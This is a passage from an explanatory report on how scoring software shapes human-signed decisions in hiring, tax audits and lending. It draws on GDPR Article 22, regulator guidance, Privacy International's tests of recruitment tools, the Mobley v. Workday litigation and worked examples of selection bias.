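# Decisions signed by a person but shaped by a model: hiring, tax checks and lending

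## How a model can shape a decision before a person signs it

Employers, tax authorities and banks often use software to score job applicants, flag tax returns or estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. A recruiter, tax official or loan officer then makes the decision and signs it. Lawyers and computer scientists call this decision support, or semi-automated decision-making, as opposed to full automation, in which no person takes part. How much the two differ in practice depends on what happens between the software's assessment and the person's signature.

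In an invented case, a logistics company advertises a planning job and receives 900 applications. Its recruiting software scores each one from 0 to 100, and the recruiter's screen lists only the 120 applicants who scored 70 or more. One applicant scores 64 because the software misread the dates on her CV and counted three years of work as a gap. A week later she gets a rejection letter with the recruiter's name at the bottom. The recruiter never opened her application and sent all 780 rejection letters by pressing one button.

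### From the data to the signature

Hiring, tax checks and lending all follow the same steps. A model takes in data about a person and produces a score, rank, flag or recommendation (the model output). A rule turns that output into options, and a reviewer then sees some of the cases and signs the decision. Two organisations are usually involved. The deployer is the employer, tax authority or lender that uses the system, and the vendor builds it or supplies the score.

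*Explaining algorithms and automation* (Binns 2019), a guide for lawyers, uses a bank loan to illustrate the early steps of such a decision. A learning algorithm takes past borrowers' salaries and records of who defaulted, and fits a model that estimates a new applicant's probability of default. A separate rule then denies credit if that probability is above a threshold. This threshold, or cut-off, separates people who go forward from those who do not, and it is not part of the model. An applicant with an estimated risk of 8% gets the loan from a bank with a 10% cut-off but not from one with a 5% cut-off, although both banks run the same model on the same data. Someone at each bank chose the cut-off, probably months before the person applied.

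Under a ranking, whether someone reads an application depends on who else applied, so an application that scores 64 might be read only in a month with few applicants. Under a queue, it depends on staffing. An office that can examine 500 tax returns takes the 500 with the highest risk scores and accepts the rest without examining them.

The data need as much scrutiny as the rule. Binns gives the example of a model meant to predict reoffending but trained on arrests, because arrests are what the police record. If officers stop one group more often than another, the model's scores reflect the policing as well as the crime. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell how much is due to each.

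A system can shape a decision without using advanced AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts systems that run on fixed, hand-written rules. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) observes that even a recommendation follows a series of automated steps in which the system has already determined which data matter and what to infer from them.

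### Three ways of shaping a decision

A model can remove a case before anyone looks at it. Hiring shows this most clearly, since a vacancy may draw hundreds of applications and the employer needs to read only enough of them to fill it. This can happen even when the software hides no one. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes a case study of a recruitment tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager open every file. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice starts with the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated, even if the manager clicks to confirm them.

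A model can also choose which cases officials examine closely. Tax is the clearest example, because no authority can examine every return. A risk flag sends a return or a benefit claim to an official for closer examination. It doesn't decide what the person owes, but it shapes the result even if the official reaches the right answer every time. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 taxpayers each include 100 people who underpaid. The system flags 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, and within each group it does no better than chance. Officials who make no mistakes will find about 20 underpayers in the first group and about 5 in the second. They will also examine about 180 honest taxpayers in the first group, compared with about 45 in the second.

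Deployers tend to describe this kind of sorting as administration. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office ran a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave more scrutiny to those rated higher risk. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on that defence. But Binns argues that even if a person takes every decision, the sorting step determines the type and quality of human judgement each applicant gets.

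A Dutch court partly agreed with this view in a case about SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that a risk report significantly affects the person it concerns, even though it has no legal effect of its own.

The last way is to influence how the reviewer judges a case they do read. Lending is the best example, though an imperfect one, because many lenders also automatically refuse applicants who score below a cut-off. When a loan officer does consider an application, the credit score is in the file with the payslips and bank statements, and it affects how the officer reads them. The officer may see an irregular income as a sign of enterprise if the score is high, but as a sign of trouble if it is low.

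Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, but an officer may also have sensible motives for deferring to the model. According to the EDPS, staff may feel unqualified to dispute a calculation they cannot reproduce, and may fear the consequences of an override (a decision that departs from the model output) if the output later proves right. The incentives favor following the model, because an officer who lends against a low score and sees the borrower default has made a personal mistake, whereas one who turns away a good borrower because of a low score will probably never find out.

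Reviewers also sometimes ignore good information from a model. As Binns points out, they may follow its output for one group of people and set it aside for another, which can lead to biased decisions even when the score is unbiased.

### Formal sign-off and meaningful human involvement

The amount of work behind a signature can vary widely. Formal sign-off is human approval that the organisation records but that had little chance of changing the outcome. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The recruiter in the invented case had the authority and could have opened any of the 900 files, but lacked the time and any prompt to look below the line.

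The ICO similarly asks whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, or simply applies what the system produced. In one of its examples, a recruiter meets this test by going through every score and profile, reading the interview answers and deciding on each candidate with the CVs to hand. Helping to design the tool is not enough, even if the hiring manager chose the weights behind the scores, because that work happens long before anyone applies.

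A deployer can do a good deal to move a review from one category to the other, mostly through routine measures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether the job description expressly allows overrides, whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, and whether the organisation records and analyses each override. It also suggests occasionally planting artificial errors to keep reviewers alert.

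Organisations have honest reasons for wanting a person to sign. A rejected borrower or a judge needs someone who has to explain the decision when asked. The reviewer is also the last person who can stop a wrong output before it takes effect. The EDPS gives the example of a benefit claim in which income records conflict with the declared income. An official could sort this out, but a fixed set of criteria might not. In the invented case, a recruiter who opened the CV would have noticed the misread dates in a minute or so.

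But 780 applications at three minutes each take 39 hours, a full working week, which is the time the company bought the software to save. The more time employers spend correcting errors, the less the software saves them. The EDPS also says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design, and that the organisation should not use it until someone has fixed it.

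Organisations also have a legal reason to involve a person, and it can displace the others. The special rules on automated decisions do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers that the ICO dealt with believed they were exempt because a manager picked the candidates, but the evidence it saw indicated that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

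### Why the word "solely" matters

The special rules come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its first paragraph, quoted in full in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their reliability or economic situation. The right applies only to decisions that have legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly" affect them.

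Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, covers all three fields. It lists the monitoring of tax evasion as something that a law may authorise, and it gives recruitment "without any human intervention" and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples of what Article 22 restricts.

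Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". Read literally, it means that any human contribution takes a decision outside the article and removes the safeguards in paragraph 3. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgement and so appears to fall outside Article 22. It describes the provision's predecessor, from a 1995 directive, as a dead letter. Regulators have long refused to count a token gesture as human involvement, and UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The GDPR's general duties, such as having a lawful basis for using the data, apply whether or not a person signs.

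The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and that talks on a final text can start once the European Parliament settles its own.

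The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Its law relies mainly on notices and discrimination claims, and neither depends much on whether a person signed the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, requires credit agencies to disclose a consumer's score on request and describe the key factors that lowered it, however a lender later uses the score. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot suggests that European regulators might borrow the idea.

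### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 refers to "a decision", in the singular, but several steps in the chain could count as one. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Binns and the legal scholar Michael Veale address this problem by contrasting single-step automation, where data go in and a decision comes out, with multi-stage profiling, where automated and manual steps follow one another and may treat different people differently. Their examples are stylised versions of real systems, so they can show how the law might miss something but not how often it does.

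It can be hard to tell which step is the decision. In the invented case it could be the score of 64, the cut-off at 70, the click or the letter. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, draw such a chain of steps and write "Decision?" beside each one. They would count rankings and recommendations that lead to a particular result as decisions, because otherwise an organisation could escape Article 22 by adding a person whose involvement changes nothing. They concede the objection that such a broad reading makes the word "solely" redundant, and courts assume that legislators include each word for a purpose. The Court of Justice has since accepted that a credit score can itself be the decision when lenders draw strongly on it.

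It is similarly unclear when a step counts as significant. Most people whose tax return is flagged may end up owing nothing more. Binns and Veale ask whether a step is significant for everyone who goes through it, because of what it could lead to, or only for those it ends up affecting.

They also argue that automation early in the chain can rule out later outcomes, however good the human work is. Had the recruiter read all 120 listed applications twice and interviewed 20 people, the applicant with 64 points would still have had no chance. Under a law that examines only the last step, the recruiter's work would be exemplary. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this focus on the final decision was perhaps the most significant of the problems, because the earlier steps determine the final decision-maker's options.

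Selective automation is the complication that fits hiring best. A process can involve plenty of human judgement overall but none for a particular group of people. An auditor who asked whether the logistics company's recruiters read applications would be told, truthfully, that they read 120 of them with care. The ICO found the same pattern among real employers. A manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate in the same process is rejected on a low score alone.

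## Hiring: the ranked list and the applicants nobody reads

Employers mostly use screening software before anyone on their staff has spoken to an applicant. UK employers told the ICO that they used it mainly for vacancies that attract many applicants and for graduate jobs, where candidates have little experience to put on a CV.

### From the CV to the signature

The software first parses the CV, extracting employers, job titles, dates, skills and qualifications into separate fields. The misread dates in the logistics company's case were a parsing error. Recruiters can easily miss such errors because the screen shows a neat profile, and they have to click to see the original CV.

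With a knock-out question, the employer writes the question and the acceptable answer, and a wrong answer ends the application. This works well enough for a driving licence or a work permit, but less well for anything that takes judgement. In *Humanless Resources*, an investigation published in July 2026, the London campaign group Privacy International tested such a question on a recruitment platform called Talenteria. The researchers asked which coding languages the applicant knew and gave "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The applicant named Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL. The software awarded one star out of four and the label "No match", partly because the applicant had mentioned languages not on the list. Talenteria (2026) replied that it intends these questions for strict requirements such as licences, and that few of its customers use them.

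The match score measures how closely what remains fits the job advertisement. Candidate Skills Match, a feature of the US company Workday's recruiting software, extracts skills from both texts and rates the fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Other products give a percentage or a mark out of ten. The employer can then set rules that sort applicants by score. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a set-up in which Talenteria let the researchers send applicants scoring below 6 to a reject folder, those from 6 to 9 to interview, and those above 9 to a pile marked for a job offer.

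Without such a rule, the score still sets the order of the list, and recruiters may also filter it. The audits in the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* found that many vendors monitored their tools for accuracy and bias. But some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred gender or ethnicity from the application, sometimes from the name alone.

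The recruiter opens files from the top of the ranked list and stops after finding enough good ones. A shortlist of perhaps five or ten applicants goes to the hiring manager, who interviews them and signs for one. The manager may be thorough and fair with all of them and may not know that a knock-out question existed.

### What language models change

Older matching software largely counted shared keywords or applied a fixed statistical model, so the same CV got the same score every time. Many newer products give the CV and the advertisement to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask it for an assessment. One advantage is that a language model can recognise that someone who "ran the night dispatch desk" has planned deliveries, even if the word "planning" never appears. As Talenteria points out, software also processes the whole CV and may bring up experience that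 a busy recruiter would miss.

The model may also help set the criteria for judging applicants. Talenteria's earlier version scored applicants on broad headings such as skills and education unless the customer changed them. The current version derives more specific criteria from the job description. A recruiter who accepts those criteria without reading them gives up one of the few choices people make at the start of the process.

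Privacy International quotes Talenteria's written reasons for scoring an applicant for a legal job 7 out of 10. According to the summary, the applicant had under three years of relevant experience, "below the 7-year threshold for a higher score", and their work lacked depth in human rights. The summary doesn't explain why these shortcomings led to a 7 rather than a 4. Such summaries read smoothly, so a recruiter could easily mistake reading one for reviewing the candidate.

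The products also change quickly. Talenteria used OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models when the researchers tried it and had moved to the GPT-5 family by the time the company replied. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can choose their own model. Two people who apply for the same job three weeks apart could therefore be scored differently, although Privacy International could not establish whether updates take effect during a recruitment round.

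### Ten copies of one CV

Privacy International ran its tests in January and February 2026, using free trials of Talenteria and a second platform, Manatal. The researchers posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, taken from the group's past vacancies. Two staff members each wrote a plain, truthful CV and sent one copy to each of the ten advertisements for their role. They also sent ten copies to a single advertisement. Then they repeated this with CVs that ChatGPT had written from their job histories and the advertisement.

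Talenteria scored ten copies of the legal officer's CV anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a cut-off at 6, two of them would have failed. The technologist's CV ranged from 1.9 to 3.3, which matters less because all ten copies would have failed. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist 28% in eight cases out of ten.

The rejection rule also worked inconsistently. When the researchers set the cut-off at 6, Talenteria moved two technologist applications that had scored 2.83 to the reject folder but did not move others with the same score. It also failed to sort three legal officer applications, including one that had scored 7. Scores from Talenteria's video interviewer varied similarly. The researchers gave scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's identical answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

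The group's complaint about a language requirement seems weaker. Manatal raised a legal officer's score from 60% to 70% after the researchers added the requirement, although the CVs listed no languages. But English met the requirement, and the CVs were presumably in English.

The CVs from ChatGPT scored higher on both platforms, even with blanks left in them, such as an education entry that read "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". The technologist's version scored about 4.5 on Talenteria, well above any score for the plain CV, and up to 78% on Manatal. The plain CVs only listed jobs and education, while ChatGPT had the advertisement and reused its wording, so the test doesn't support Privacy International's description of the result as a preference for AI-written CVs. A CV tailored by hand might have gained just as much, but nobody tested one. Talenteria gives a similar explanation,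 that a tailored CV contains more matching terms, but matching terms don't show an employer that an applicant is a good lawyer.

The study covered only two people, two products and two kinds of job, using free trials of software that has since changed. The researchers also didn't ask human recruiters to score the same CVs. Talenteria argues, surely rightly, that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. But a recruiter who is unsure can say so or ask a colleague, whereas the software displays 5.5 as if it were an exact measurement. A vendor could score each CV several times and display the range, which would at least warn the recruiter that applicants scoring 5.5 and 6.5 might be equally good.

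During the tests, a recruiter could move an applicant to another folder but not change the score, so a colleague who took over the vacancy would find a low score beside an accepted candidate. Talenteria has since let recruiters replace the score with their own, which helps with the files they open.

### Fifty files out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter opens only the 50 applications at the top of the list. 100 of the applicants are well qualified, and 30 of those are in the top 50. Even a recruiter who reads all 50 applications carefully will miss the other 70 well-qualified applicants.

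The ranking in this example is good. Fifty files picked at random would contain about five well-qualified people, while the software's top 50 contain 30. An employer with a handful of posts to fill would be delighted, and so would the recruiter, who finds three in every five files worth reading. But the recruiter sees no sign of the 70 well-qualified people further down. The employer loses little by skipping the other 950 files, and almost all of the loss falls on applicants who will never learn that they were as good as the people interviewed.

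The loss may also fall unevenly. Suppose 600 of the applicants are under 40 and 400 are 40 or older, and the top 50 contains 36 of the younger group and 14 of the older. Then 6% of the younger applicants (36/600) and 3.5% of the older ones (14/400) reach the top 50. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.58.

Suppose the recruiter invites one in five from each group on the list, though experiments suggest that real recruiters are also swayed by the score. On average that means 7.2 younger and 2.8 older people, or 1.2% and 0.7% of those who applied, so the ratio is still 0.58. To equalise those percentages, the recruiter would have to invite about six of the 36 younger applicants on the list and four of the 14 older ones. That would favour the older group by a factor of 1.7, which a recruiter who sees only the 50 files has no reason to do.

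Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A ratio of 0.58 is well below that threshold of 0.8. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age, so the threshold is only a benchmark here and has no legal force.

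The rule is crude with small numbers. If four older applicants replaced four of the younger people on the list, the rates would be 5.3% and 4.5% and the ratio 0.84, which passes. A ranking unrelated to age would put about 20 older applicants in the top 50 on average, but about one time in twenty it would put 14 or fewer there by chance. One vacancy is therefore weak evidence, but the same rates across ten vacancies of this size would be very hard to explain by chance. Checking this requires the ages and scores of everyone who applied, not only the top 50.

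### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case on this kind of screening began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Federal judge Rita F. Lin (2024) set out his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree and a history of anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages since 2017 and been rejected every time. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already working on contract in a job that he says required the same qualifications. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

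A rejection before two in the morning suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show which part of the software was responsible. The cause could have been a match score or a knock-out question that Unum wrote itself.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against employment discrimination, supported Mobley against Workday's attempt to end the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on disparate impact, which leaves such cases largely to private plaintiffs and the states.

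**The vendor as agent.** US discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer these people applied to. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to someone else. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this when they let its software advance some applicants and reject others. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected his alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers.

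Under the ruling, Workday would not be liable if it merely carried out an employer's own criteria, just as the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest. Workday probably would not be liable for a knock-out question written by the employer, but a match score from its own model is much closer to what the judge thought could make it liable.

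In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California conditionally certified a nationwide collective for the age claim against Workday, which let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join. Workday objected that there was no common policy, since each customer chooses whether to switch on the AI features and how much weight to give them. The court answered that the common policy was Workday's recommendation system. It reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older people is the same question for every member, however much weight each employer gives its output. It treated the members as alike because all had allegedly had to compete "on unequal footing".

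Under this reasoning, the injury occurs when the software ranks an applicant, before anyone signs a decision. For a person to belong to the collective, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and it must either have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection. A "low" score that a recruiter saw could be enough. Members don't have to show that they would have got the job, at least to seek an order stopping the practice, but their qualifications could matter for damages.

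Workday also argued that it does not recommend anyone, and that the collective therefore had no members. The judge found this hard to reconcile with Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven job recommendations. Workday warned that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, but the judge did not think the size of an alleged wrong was a reason to withhold notice from applicants. In July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025), she also refused to exclude applicants screened by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

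Conditional certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and its only direct consequence is that other applicants receive notice.

On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but HR Dive reported that she gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to amend them. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed very little. She was more interested in the disability claim, because the plaintiff had cancer and asthma and the complaint did not explain how screening software could have detected either.

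In response, the plaintiffs alleged that software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in a work history. On June 22 Lin allowed that claim to continue, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. She also revived the California claims, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by three lawyers at the firm Duane Morris, notes that under the order Workday is answerable under California law for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin threw out a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and a new theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, both because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday,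 Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case is over.

A less noticed order of May 29 may matter more to the outcome, because it concerns evidence. The plaintiffs had asked for the results of Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge let Workday withhold them, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because she found that Workday did not control it. The three lawyers suggest that other companies arrange their bias testing through counsel. If companies do this, applicants will find it harder to learn whether a ranking is skewed, even when the vendor already knows.

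On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

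Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable argument that a hundred rejections don't prove an algorithm is biased. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their declarations would look alike in both groups even if the software hurt older applicants' chances at the 112.

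It would be far more informative to compare how often older and younger applicants got high scores, as in the example of the 1,000 applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not done this for age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. In 2025 the judge had expected that graduation years could often be used instead.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday was its customers' agent. Lin has decided that the law permits such claims if the facts are as the plaintiffs describe. She is due to hear both of Workday's motions on March 9, 2027.

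### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried to get the same numbers without a lawsuit. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The audit reports selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, with the ratios calculated as in the four-fifths rule, but it leaves out age and disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

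The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's narrow definition of that phrase, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

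An employer whose recruiters open the top 50 files can therefore say that the score is one factor among several and that people make the choice. That may well be true for those 50 applicants, but the score alone decided the outcome for the other 950. The law treats screening as an employment decision, so there is a good argument that it covers the ranking. But each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its tool, and if it decides the law doesn't apply, it has no reason to publish anything or notify anyone.

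The audit can also miss a disparity among the applicants whose files the recruiter opens. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If the law covered age, and half of the 600 younger applicants and half of the 400 older ones scored above the median, the audit would show a perfect ratio of 1.00. The same ranking gave a ratio of 0.58 among the 50 people whose files the recruiter opened.

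Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to outsiders' difficulty in telling why an employer has posted no audit. The employer may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition because its recruiters have enough discretion.

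The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how New York City enforces the law. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department's staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

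## Tax: the risk flag that decides who is investigated

An employer can ignore most of the people who apply for a job, but a tax authority has to process every return. Its software selects the few that an official will examine and lets the rest through. Unlike a good job applicant, an honest taxpayer is usually better off if nobody opens the file.

### From old audits to new ones

For risk selection, a tax authority trains a model on records of past audits, which show what each return looked like and whether an official corrected it. The model scores each new return by how closely it resembles the corrected ones. The authority flags returns that score above a cut-off, which depends on how many returns the staff can examine. An official checks each flagged return, usually asks the taxpayer for documents, and signs the result.

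Some authorities use written rules instead of a trained model, or combine the two. The Dutch tax office runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules, according to *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion from the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. A rule might pick out first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes. A return that matches no rule is assessed automatically, while one that matches can go to an official, who may check all of it and not only the point that triggered the rule.

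Countries also differ in when a person first gets involved. In France, a central office sends local teams a list of suspicious files every quarter, and the teams use their local knowledge to decide which audits go ahead. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a program called the Dependent Database to select most of its audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that no examiner reviews the program's selections, so an examiner receives a case only after the software has chosen it.

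### How many audits start with a model

In France, data mining, which means matching and analysing large sets of tax data, selected the files for 57.3% of business audits and 63.1% of audits of individuals in 2025. The share for businesses was 13.9% in 2018, and the share for individuals was 40.3% in 2023. These official figures appear in a July 2026 report by Mathilde Feld, a member of parliament, for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. The tax administration had set a target of 50%, later treated it as more of a ceiling, and then exceeded it.

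*Bilan du contrôle fiscal* (2026), the annual tax audit results from France's budget ministry (Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics), attributes these shares to artificial intelligence. It also gives lower shares, 52% and 54.6%, for the files that certain groups of offices closed. Either way, software now proposes more than half of French tax audits. The term "artificial intelligence" overstates the method, though, since many of the lists simply contain every file with an anomaly under a particular tax provision.

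Data mining brought in €2.8 billion in 2025, about a sixth of the €17.1 billion in tax and penalties that officials assessed after audits. In 2023, an audit from a data-mining list produced €3,473 on average, while one chosen by local staff produced €16,676. Feld argues from these figures that staff choose better than software. But software may well supply more of the quick, simple checks, and the administration doesn't record how long each audit takes, so nobody can say which method raises more per hour of work.

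Five remote offices handle simple cases of this kind for the whole country. In 2025 they used information from AI to open 29,751 files on individuals. According to the Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics, about 77% of the files they closed led to extra tax, an average of roughly €2,800 per closed file. The other 23%, nearly 7,000 files, led to no extra tax.

The Dependent Database, which the IRS has used since 2001, selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA), reports that in 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model within the same system and developed two machine-learning models to test against it. One of the machine-learning models would replace all the existing rules, including the checks on whether a child is related to and lives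 with the claimant.

### A model that learns from its own flags

A tax authority learns whether a return was correct only by auditing it, so the training data cover only people whom earlier staff or software chose to examine. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose two towns each send in 10,000 claims, and 5% of the claims from each town are wrong. Last year officials examined 900 claims from the first town and found 45 errors, and examined 100 from the second and found 5. If the model's developers treat every unexamined claim as correct, the first town appears to have an error rate of 0.45% and the second a rate of 0.05%. The model will rate the first town as nine times as risky, so officials will go back there and find more errors, which the developers will add to the training data.

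More careful developers would count only the examined claims, which gives 5% for both towns. But 100 claims is a small sample. Officials might by chance have found only two errors in the second town, and the model would then estimate its error rate at 2%. If all the officials now went to the first town, no new data would correct that estimate. If they had found nine errors instead, the estimate would have been 9%, so they would have gone to the second town and found that the rate was about 5%. Checks chosen this way tend to correct overestimates but can leave underestimates in place for years.

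The records of past audits can also be wrong. The IRS conducts most EITC audits by post, and if the taxpayer doesn't reply, it usually disallows the claim and records the audit as having led to a change. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2024 that the IRS division responsible uses past results to plan new audits. The division could therefore end up selecting people who are unlikely to answer letters rather than people who are likely to have broken the rules. IRS officials told the GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and the GAO added that low-income people may be hard to reach because they move often.

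The remedy is to examine some returns at random. Between 2010 and 2014 the IRS audited roughly 13,500 to 15,500 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line. These audits show what the usual selection misses, but they are expensive and impose a long examination on people who have given no cause for suspicion. French tax officials told the Assemblée nationale that they use a looser version of the idea, trying to cover the whole population so that no group goes unchecked.

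### Equal treatment after an unequal flag

Suppose an authority receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its software flags 1,000 claims, of which 800 are correct. This is quite a good model, because one flagged claim in five is wrong, compared with one in fifty overall. Officials examine all 1,000 and wrongly penalise 80 of the 800 people whose claims were correct.

Suppose a minority group made 10% of the correct claims (9,800 of 98,000) but 40% of those the software wrongly flagged (320 of 800).

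| | Minority group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 9,800 | 88,200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 320 | 480 |
| People wrongly penalised | 32 | 48 |
| Share of correct claims | 0.33% | 0.054% |

Members of the minority who filed correctly are six times as likely to receive a wrongful penalty, although the officials treat every file alike. A supervisor who checked the officials' work would find the same 10% error rate for both groups and conclude, rightly, that the officials were not biased. Better training might halve the error rate and reduce the number of people wrongly penalized to 40, but the ratio would still be six to one.

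If the authority instead chose 1,000 claims by lottery, officials would examine about 980 correct claims and wrongly penalise 98 people, or 0.1% of each group. They would find only 20 of the wrong claims, compared with 200 using the model. Using the model also leads to slightly fewer wrongful penalties overall, but it triples the risk of one for honest members of the minority and nearly halves it for everyone else.

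The authority might reply that the minority makes more wrong claims, so the software is bound to flag more of its members. That could well be true, and it might explain the flags, but it doesn't help the 32 people, who filed correctly.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

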